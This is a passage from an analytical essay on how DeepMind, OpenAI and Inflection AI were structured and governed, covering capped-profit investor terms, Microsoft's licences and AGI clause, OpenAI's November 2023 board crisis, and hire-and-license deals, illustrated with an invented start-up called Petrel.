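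Google had bought DeepMind largely for its researchers, many of whom felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson argues that this gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google would rather have them working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind was also good for Google's reputation. Some 280 million people had watched AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, and by 2019 Google faced accusations of invading users' privacy and spreading fake news. If Hassabis had left, he could have told an attentive public that he didn't trust Google with AGI.

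OpenAI's staff had more bargaining power in November 2023 than DeepMind's founders had. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft was ready to hire them and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. DeepMind's founders had a commitment for a fifth of the $5 billion they sought and no comparable offer of computing power. At DeepMind's 2017 rate of losses, $5 billion would have lasted more than ten years, but its costs soon rose. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders' threat to leave was probably enough to keep Google negotiating, but it weakened each year the talks continued.

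### Google's case for keeping DeepMind

Google had bought DeepMind and then covered its losses, and the founders were asking it to hand the company to an organization that could never pay a dividend or be sold. Alphabet's directors owed their duties to Alphabet and its stockholders, so they would have needed something valuable in return, such as a long and exclusive license to DeepMind's technology. But a license broad enough to satisfy them might have left Google in practical control of the technology the founders wanted to protect.

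UK law has no direct procedure for turning a company with shares into one limited by guarantee. Google would probably have had to transfer the staff and technology to a new company, or license the technology to it, and each asset would have needed its own justification.

Google also regarded AI as central to its business. In *Google DeepMind*, the April 2023 announcement of DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google had been "AI-first" since 2016 because AI was the most significant way to carry out its mission. They argued that one team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress and could build more capable systems more safely. If that is right, a separate DeepMind would have meant duplicated work and two groups competing for the same scarce chips.

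In Kantrowitz's October 2026 interview *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai says that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that Google's AI researchers can have the computers. He adds that building the most advanced models lets a company see new capabilities earlier than others do. Few companies would give up that revenue for a laboratory they didn't control.

These statements date from after the talks, when Google depended far more on DeepMind than it had in 2017. In 2017 DeepMind contributed little to Google's products, and some insiders told Hodson that even its celebrated savings on data-center energy were overblown. The commercial argument for keeping it rested mostly on what it might do later, and the merged laboratory has since borne that out by building Gemini. But Google's case meets the founders' objection that one corporation shouldn't control AGI only if one trusts Google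 to use it responsibly, and the founders had wanted a legal guarantee of that.

### An ethics board of Google executives

DeepMind got another ethics board instead of independence. Hassabis told staff in 2021 that the board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that most members would be senior Google executives. Alphabet would have needed two independent votes to get its way under the three-way plan, but Google executives were a majority on the new board. They may well have understood the technology better than outsiders would, but they worked for the company that stood to profit from it, and a refusal on ethical grounds could have blocked a colleague's product.

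Google had tried outside advisers two years earlier. On March 26, 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people who would advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also drew criticism because it came so soon after the protests against Project Maven.

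Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had held a meeting. The company said the council couldn't work as planned in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The dispute had been almost entirely about who sat on the council, although its members could only give advice. Google had created the seats with a blog post and could remove them the same way, because members had no legal right to a seat that would have let them stay and argue.

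DeepMind's founders didn't always share power themselves. When Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, he appointed an independent panel to review its work. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member from outside management, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members had a different kind of power because they owed the company no duty of confidentiality and could criticize it in public. Google's executives couldn't easily do that on DeepMind's later board, but the panel still couldn't prevent DeepMind Health from becoming part of Google.

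### One share

DeepMind's main UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is still an ordinary company limited by shares. It has one share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names the holder as DeepMind Holdings Limited, another UK company, which Alphabet ultimately controls. Companies House, the UK's company register, records that DeepMind Holdings has the right to appoint and remove DeepMind Technologies' directors. In 2024 the directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. DeepMind Technologies paid a dividend of £175 million in 2023, which a global interest company could not have done.

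The accounts also suggest that DeepMind Technologies now has few of the resources it would need to operate independently. Other Alphabet companies employ all its staff and charge it for their time. At the end of 2024 its equipment was worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings, so the computers that train its models must belong to someone else. Nearly all its £1.3 billion of revenue came from research for the rest of the group. An independent DeepMind would have to hire its own staff from Google and find computers and customers. In its annual report, the company still describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but that doesn't stop its shareholder from replacing the directors.

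Google DeepMind is a division of Google with staff in several countries, and its leadership changed in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in 2012, now runs the division as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. The announcement mentions no board for Hassabis to chair. Under the announced plan, he will advise the division's leaders and work with Pichai on strategy for AGI.

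Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the reorganization to delayed models and a series of senior departures. Sen (2026), in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, reports that employees saw the reorganization as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, partly because Kavukcuoglu doesn't have the title of chief executive. They had also been through what Sen calls a bruising internal fight over defense contracts. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision, saying he wanted time to influence how AGI turns out.

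Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that being at the frontier of AI was "priority zero". *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) puts Alphabet's expected 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at around $205 billion. The $5 billion that DeepMind's founders once hoped to raise equals about nine days of spending at that rate.

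Google is still willing to help some of its researchers become independent. On the day Hassabis changed jobs, the company announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of its most senior engineers, were leaving to start a public benefit corporation for research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google will be a founding investor and will supply cloud computing, but it will keep Gemini.

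## The capped-profit company: OpenAI from 2019

DeepMind's founders wanted a company that could never pay a dividend, which left them little to offer potential funders. OpenAI compromised in 2019 by creating a capped-profit company that could pay investors up to a limit but stayed under its nonprofit's control.

Many of the private terms became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which he accused his co-founders of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether he was right about the structure. The emails, memos and testimony are still useful evidence of how the structure worked.

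### Why the nonprofit wanted investors

OpenAI started in 2015 with donations, and for a while it got computing power cheaply because cloud companies wanted a famous customer. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to court filings that GeekWire examined, and in 2016 Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 Microsoft servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told colleagues that the cost made the request "a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead.

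OpenAI announced the new company in the post *OpenAI LP* (2019), saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff and knew of no existing legal form that suited it. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that donors to a nonprofit are harder to persuade because they never get their money back. OpenAI also wanted to offer its researchers something like start-up stock.

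### The 2019 structure

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute to it and share the profits but have little say in management. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

All of them signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial interests. The paperwork opened with a warning to this effect in a large purple box. A later version of the warning appears in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of OpenAI's companies. It says that the company may never make a profit and may spend all its cash on research without paying its members anything. OpenAI's investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune,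 2025).

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

These rules left room for very large personal interests. Sutskever was a director, and by November 2023 his vested stake was worth about $4 billion, according to messages described in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). He could keep both the stake and his board seat as long as most of his fellow directors had no stake. A director could also benefit from OpenAI without holding equity. Altman held none, but Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board had been concerned to learn that, as she understood it, he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund while sitting on the board as someone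 with no financial interest in the company.

Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated each partner's cap separately and expected to negotiate lower caps in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Sutskever compared the equity to a bond, because OpenAI would owe a finite amount and could become a nonprofit again once it had paid everyone. Unlike a bond, the equity had no repayment date.

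### How high is 100 times?

Suppose Petrel, the invented start-up, adopts this structure, and an investor pays $1 billion for 5% of its profits, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $100 billion. The investor would reach the cap only after Petrel had distributed a total of $2 trillion. If Petrel eventually distributes $3 trillion, the investor's 5% share would be $150 billion without the cap. With the cap, the investor receives $100 billion and the other $50 billion goes to the nonprofit.

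Whatever the size of the stake, a cap of 100 times binds only if the company pays out 100 times what it was worth when the investor bought in. Paying $1 billion for 5% values Petrel at $20 billion, so that investor reaches the cap when total payouts reach $2 trillion. A lower cap for a later investor isn't necessarily stricter. An investor who joins when Petrel is worth $200 billion and accepts a cap of ten times will also reach it at $2 trillion.

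In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap grow by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The trial confirmed the increase, at least for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, rising 20% annually from 2025. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures on the witness stand. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Musk's lawyer said the increases would more than double the target in less than four years. That is right only if they compound, since adding 20% of the original target each year would take five years to double it.

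If the cap grew by 20% a year, it would rise from 100 times the investment to about 207 times after four years (100 × 1.2⁴). Petrel's investor could then collect about $207 billion, and Petrel would have to distribute over $4.1 trillion before the cap limited the investor's share. If Petrel distributed $3 trillion, the nonprofit would lose the whole $50 billion it was due under the fixed cap.

A growing cap can also rise faster than the company pays, so the obligation Sutskever described as finite might never have ended. The cap on Petrel's investor would rise by $20 billion in its first year of growth, and Petrel would have to distribute $400 billion that year for the investor's 5% share to match the increase. Microsoft's $92 billion target would have risen by about $18 billion in the first year.

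There is a reasonable case for letting the cap grow somewhat over time. An investor who gets back six times its money after ten years has earned about 20% a year, but if the payment takes twenty years, the return falls to about 9%. A fixed cap therefore gives investors a reason to press for early payment, even though the structure is meant to reduce haste. Raising the cap by 20% a year removes most of that pressure but passes the cost of delay to the nonprofit.

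### Who was to be paid first

OpenAI reduced its caps in later rounds, as it had said it would. The University of Michigan invested $20 million early on, with a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, according to The Next Web. That amount was the most the university could receive, and it matches the cap of 100 times the investment. Microsoft's multiples come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes.

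| Investment | Amount | Initial cap | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, early round | $20 million | 100 times | $2 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |

The filing gives only one side's account, but the multiples are probably right, because Microsoft's three maximums add up to $92 billion, exactly the target in Microsoft's own memo.

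The 2019 announcement gave no order of payment beyond saying that the nonprofit would own whatever remained above the caps. Later documents fill in much of the order under the 2023 terms:

1. Michigan and other early investors came ahead of Microsoft, according to Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report on a court exhibit.
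2. Microsoft was entitled to 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that, according to Siegler.
3. The nonprofit received about 2% of profits while investors were still waiting for their targets.
4. After everyone had reached their targets, the nonprofit received all the rest.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the total of the targets at $275 billion. Musk's lawyers put the outside investors' targets at $261 billion in their filing. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value placed on the intellectual property it had contributed. Microsoft's target was fifteen times the nonprofit's. Schizer pointed out that the 20% increases would also reduce the amount eventually left for the nonprofit.

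### What Microsoft got besides a capped return

Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had warned that Google was ahead in training large models and that Microsoft lacked the experience to catch up quickly. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of OpenAI's first investment round and that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

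In an email that month, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud computing than from the investment. The cap didn't apply to that revenue, or to sales of Microsoft's own products built on OpenAI's models. By March 2025 the partnership had brought Microsoft about $9.5 billion in direct revenue, according to testimony reported by GeekWire.

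Microsoft also gained the power to block some of OpenAI's decisions. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board and had never refused a request for approval. Microsoft could still have had influence, because OpenAI would have had little reason to propose a deal it expected Microsoft to reject.

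Before Microsoft's largest investment, OpenAI also had a revenue target. Mira Murati, who became its chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue so that Microsoft would keep investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team. Microsoft was then far from its maximum return, so the cap did not reduce its interest in faster sales.

### The clause that withheld AGI

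The nonprofit tried to limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology through the terms of the licence. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could choose whether to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. Microsoft's rights grew with its investments. The 2021 agreement covered any model OpenAI developed while it was in force, and the 2023 agreement covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property. According to Musk's lawyers, both still excluded AGI.

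OpenAI said the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, which the charter defines in general terms but gives no test for. VentureBeat questioned whether half a dozen people should decide something on which experts disagree so widely. Declaring AGI would also have been extremely expensive for Microsoft, which would have lost access to the most valuable systems just as they arrived.

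The 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI in a way that suited investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents put these profits at about $100 billion. If that report is accurate, the board had much less discretion than OpenAI's public description suggested. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still not be AGI under the contract if it couldn't earn enough. The clause would have kept the technology from Microsoft only once OpenAI could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft its maximum return.

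In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 whatever OpenAI achieves, though it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through other cloud companies, but its nonprofit can no longer cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, by declaring AGI.

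### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details settled case by case. The reasoning was that two companies racing to build AGI might both skip safety work, and either could end the race by dropping out.

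In 2019 OpenAI told investors it was willing to merge with such a rival even if they received reduced payouts or none. But Microsoft's approval rights, which date from the same year, covered mergers. OpenAI could have helped the rival informally, for example by lending it researchers, but a merger would have needed the consent of Microsoft, which stood to lose up to $20 billion.

The promise was also hard to put into practice. OpenAI would have had to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, probably without seeing the competitor's unpublished work. The competitor would also have had to want the help. No outsider had an obvious right to sue if OpenAI broke the promise, and its directors could always have said that the rival wasn't careful enough. The promise may still have influenced staff who took it seriously. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 statement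 of principles leaves the promise out. The old charter stayed on OpenAI's website.

### Does a cap make investors more careful?

OpenAI argued that capping returns would remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The argument depends on investors favouring whatever raises their expected return. A reckless launch may raise it, because investors share the gains if the launch succeeds while other people suffer much of the harm if it fails. A cap takes away gains beyond a certain size, so an investor who can already expect to reach the cap safely has no reason to gamble for more.

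A profit cap can give an investor a reason to prefer caution. Suppose Petrel can launch a system carefully and be certain of distributing $2 trillion, or launch it early with an even chance of distributing $6 trillion or nothing. Without a cap, its investor's 5% share is worth $100 billion if Petrel launches carefully and $150 billion on average if it launches early. If the investor's return is capped at $100 billion, the early launch is worth only $50 billion on average, so the investor should prefer the careful one.

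If every payout were a tenth as large, the careful launch would give the investor $10 billion and the gamble would give it $15 billion on average. The cap would be too high to affect either payout. Companies make many of their important safety decisions at this stage, while they are still trying to become profitable.

Even when the cap does bind, the excess still goes to the nonprofit that controls the company. The nonprofit's directors can't keep the money for themselves, which makes them safer judges than investors, but they might still take a large risk for the good they could do with it.

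Musk testified that whether a cap kept OpenAI true to its nonprofit origins depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" cap the company was "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune (2026). He owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he had an obvious interest in saying this, but Hood had made much the same point privately when Microsoft was about to invest.

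The caps turned out to be easier to reach than they had seemed in 2019. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about three times Schizer's total for the targets. This made the caps more useful to the public and much more objectionable to investors. Investors can accept a limit they never expect to reach, but once the company succeeds, they have good reason to ask for its removal.

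### Keeping the windfall for the public

Another argument for the cap is that it would stop investors from keeping all the wealth AGI might create. If AGI does most valuable work, the company that owns it could collect a large part of the world's income. In 2020 Altman imagined OpenAI capturing "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Under the cap, investors would receive enough to justify their risk, and the nonprofit would use the rest for everyone's benefit.

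The objection that the cap was too high weakens this argument less than it weakens the argument about incentives. If AGI produced tens of trillions of dollars in profit, even a cap of 100 times investment would leave most of it to the nonprofit. The public would get very little if the company were only as successful as the largest ones today, but the cap was never meant for that case. The argument also assumes that the nonprofit's directors would spend this fortune well, though no voters or stockholders could replace them if they didn't.

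It also assumes that the cap would still exist when the money arrived. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes". The nonprofit's board could agree with investors to loosen the cap, and both could have good reasons to do so, since investors wanted more profit and the nonprofit needed their money for its work. The public stood to lose from any such agreement but had no part in negotiating it. State attorneys general could intervene on the public's behalf because OpenAI, Inc. was a charity, which gave the cap better protection than DeepMind's contract with Google had. However, their review came after the parties most interested in the deal had begun to negotiate it.

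The need for capital made it hard for the nonprofit to keep the cap on returns. Microsoft alone had spent or committed more than $100 billion on OpenAI by 2026, counting its investment, data centers and hosting costs. Investors could instead put their money into Anthropic or xAI, which didn't limit returns. OpenAI could have kept the cap and grown more slowly, but its charter says it must be at the leading edge of AI to have any influence on how the technology affects society, and it is difficult to turn down investors if you accept that premise.

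### What the nonprofit exchanged in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps. Investors, employees and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, all received ordinary stock in the new public benefit corporation. The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps and got about 26% of the company, plus a warrant entitling it to more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

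The foundation exchanged a claim that would be paid last for one that ranks equally with other investors' claims. Taylor (2025), the foundation's chair, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the old terms, it might have waited decades to receive more than its 2%, and it would never have received much if OpenAI had done only moderately well.

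Schizer's figures give a rough idea of when each arrangement is better for the foundation. If investors' targets had stayed at their 2023 level, the old terms would have paid the foundation more than a 26% stake would once total payouts passed about $363 billion. If the targets had instead risen 20% a year for four years, that threshold would have been roughly $750 billion. These sums leave out the warrant, the targets of investors who joined after 2023, and any later sale of stock that shrinks the foundation's percentage.

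The difference is greatest if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the cap was designed for. If OpenAI eventually distributed $3 trillion, the foundation would receive $780 billion from a 26% stake, compared with about $2.7 trillion under the fixed caps. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, regards the exchange as the largest transfer of its kind from the public to private interests. That judgment assumes OpenAI could have raised enough money to become so valuable with the caps in place, but its investors had been making it clear that they wanted the caps removed.

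## Gaining an AI company's staff and technology without buying it

OpenAI's investors had to negotiate to remove the profit caps. In a hire-and-license deal, a large company can leave a start-up's protections in place, because it hires the staff and licenses the technology without buying shares.

Suppose Petrel, the start-up, has 100 employees and a trust that elects three of its five directors. The search company offers everyone a job and pays Petrel $600 million for a non-exclusive license to use its model and code, which Petrel still owns. Ninety employees accept. The trust still elects most of Petrel's board, but that board now oversees ten people and a model that hardly anyone is improving. The search company will build the next model, and the trust has no power there.

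Petrel's investors may be happy with the deal. If Petrel pays out the whole fee, the venture fund with 40% of the shares gets $240 million on its $40 million investment. The deal probably doesn't need a stockholder vote, because Petrel hasn't sold its assets. US merger rules generally treat an exclusive license, but not a non-exclusive one, as the purchase of an asset, which the parties may have to report in advance.

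Petrel's directors must sign the license, so a determined trust could choose directors who would refuse. But employees can still resign, and an AI model loses value quickly once its developers leave. Refusing also doesn't help if the large company already has a license from an earlier investment, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors who held no equity. The independent directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

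On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered the board's ability to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Toner testified that the board had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, and had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side (Lopatto, 2026). The board wanted Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more people who left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

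By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he feared Altman and Brockman would start their own company or go to Google or xAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." McCauley testified that directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

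On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been pushing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Over 700 of the 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Shear also threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

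On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

### What Microsoft's offer changed

Microsoft already had most of what it would have needed to continue OpenAI's work. Its 2023 license covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, and OpenAI's models ran in its data centers. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft could also place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI, and Nadella acknowledged that they would make up one in ten of OpenAI's engineers. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have completed the transfer without any new agreement from the nonprofit.

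Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. The American Bazaar gives Microsoft's estimate of the cost as nearly $25 billion. Even the lower figure is almost twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. Many of them held equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back, in addition to any loyalty they felt. Microsoft's offer let them threaten to leave while risking less of that money.

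According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they decided how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. The offer made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage. The directors could have kept their seats, but OpenAI's researchers would have been working for an ordinary corporation with no obligation to that mission.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". Some staff would certainly have left even without his offer, as Brockman and Pachocki already had. But they would probably have gone to several different employers, most of which had no right to use OpenAI's code. Microsoft could have hired nearly all the staff and let them keep working with the same models.

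Microsoft had no right to appoint OpenAI's directors, but it influenced who joined the new board. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about candidates. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. Nadella said the board could have ignored him, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Even so, the directors had just seen Microsoft offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff, so they had good reason to care what Nadella thought. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

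### Was the dismissal about safety?

In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed a review for OpenAI's new board. According to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

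The former directors say much the same about trust, but connect it more closely with safety. McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also doubted that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Sutskever had spent about a year compiling a 52-page record of what he considered a pattern of lying by Altman, according to Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI's profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman*. He said he supported Altman's return after Microsoft made its offer and 95% of employees threatened to quit.

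These accounts are compatible with the review. The board doesn't seem to have acted to stop a particular dangerous product. But part-time directors learn about safety problems mostly from the chief executive, so if they can't trust him, they can't do much about safety.

The board probably weakened its position by the way it handled the dismissal. It didn't give staff a detailed explanation, and Nadella, who said he couldn't get a straight answer from it, called it "amateur city." The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence on the first day. But that would have required preparation, and the directors could hardly consult widely without Altman finding out. Publishing the evidence also wouldn't have changed the value of the employees' equity, which depended heavily on OpenAI staying together.

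### The approach to Anthropic

During the crisis, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman and discussed merging the two companies. The Information reported at the time that Amodei quickly declined the job. Sutskever recalled in a deposition that Anthropic initially showed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute's summary says "practical obstacles" soon ended the talks. Sutskever said Toner was either the source of the idea or its strongest supporter. Toner disputed his account on social media, though she later testified that she had thought a merger "worth considering among our set of difficult options".

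A merger with Anthropic might have solved the board's main problem by providing researchers to replace those who were about to leave. It would also have resembled the promise in OpenAI's charter to join forces with a safety-conscious rival. The board could dismiss a chief executive on its own authority, but under the 2019 terms it needed Microsoft's consent for a merger. Anthropic's own large investors included Amazon and Google, both competitors of Microsoft.

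### Inflection AI

Four months later, Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection AI. Inflection was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against stockholders' returns. Mustafa Suleyman, who had pressed Google to accept a safety board at DeepMind, founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Its aim was "creating personal AI for everyone", and its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be emotionally supportive.

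Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated, and the most detailed public account of the terms is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Besides the job offers, there were four agreements:

- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Microsoft made a separate payment for a waiver, in which Inflection and its stockholders gave up any claims over the hiring.
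- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period.

Microsoft also took over computing clusters. The CMA kept the sums confidential, but press reports put the payments at about $650 million, roughly $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver.

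The Information reported that Inflection's early investors would receive 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times, and that both groups would keep their shares. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft's payments alone couldn't have covered those returns for every investor. Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both companies, said all Inflection's investors would have a good outcome.

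Microsoft announced the hiring on March 19, 2024. Suleyman became chief executive of its new consumer AI division, and Simonyan became the division's chief scientist. Inflection appointed Sean White chief executive the same day and turned to selling AI to businesses. Pi stayed online, but in August Inflection limited how much free users could talk to it, to reduce the strain on its computers. Inflection was still a PBC and owned its model, but most of the people who had set out to build a personal AI for everyone had left.

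Inside Microsoft, Inflection's original plan depends on executives who answer to an ordinary corporation's board and have no duty under Inflection's charter. Suleyman's team could argue that it had taken the mission along, since it continued to work on consumer AI and now had Microsoft's money. Inflection had also been struggling to attract users and might have abandoned the plan anyway.

OpenAI's board opposed the loss of its staff, while Inflection agreed to the move and accepted payment for it. The deal included a waiver, apparently because Inflection's stockholders had claims worth paying to remove. The people entitled to bring those claims received the money, while the users Pi was supposed to benefit had no part in the negotiation.

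### When hiring counts as a merger

The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which UK law defines as all or part of a business's activities. Buying equipment or hiring people on the open market doesn't normally count as acquiring one.

Microsoft argued that it had only hired individual Inflection employees and licensed the company's technology. It said that employees had resigned and accepted its offers individually, that no minimum number had to accept, and that others had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Inflection kept its products and could still license its technology to others. Microsoft said it had needed the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued, and that it had put them to work on its own assistant, Copilot.

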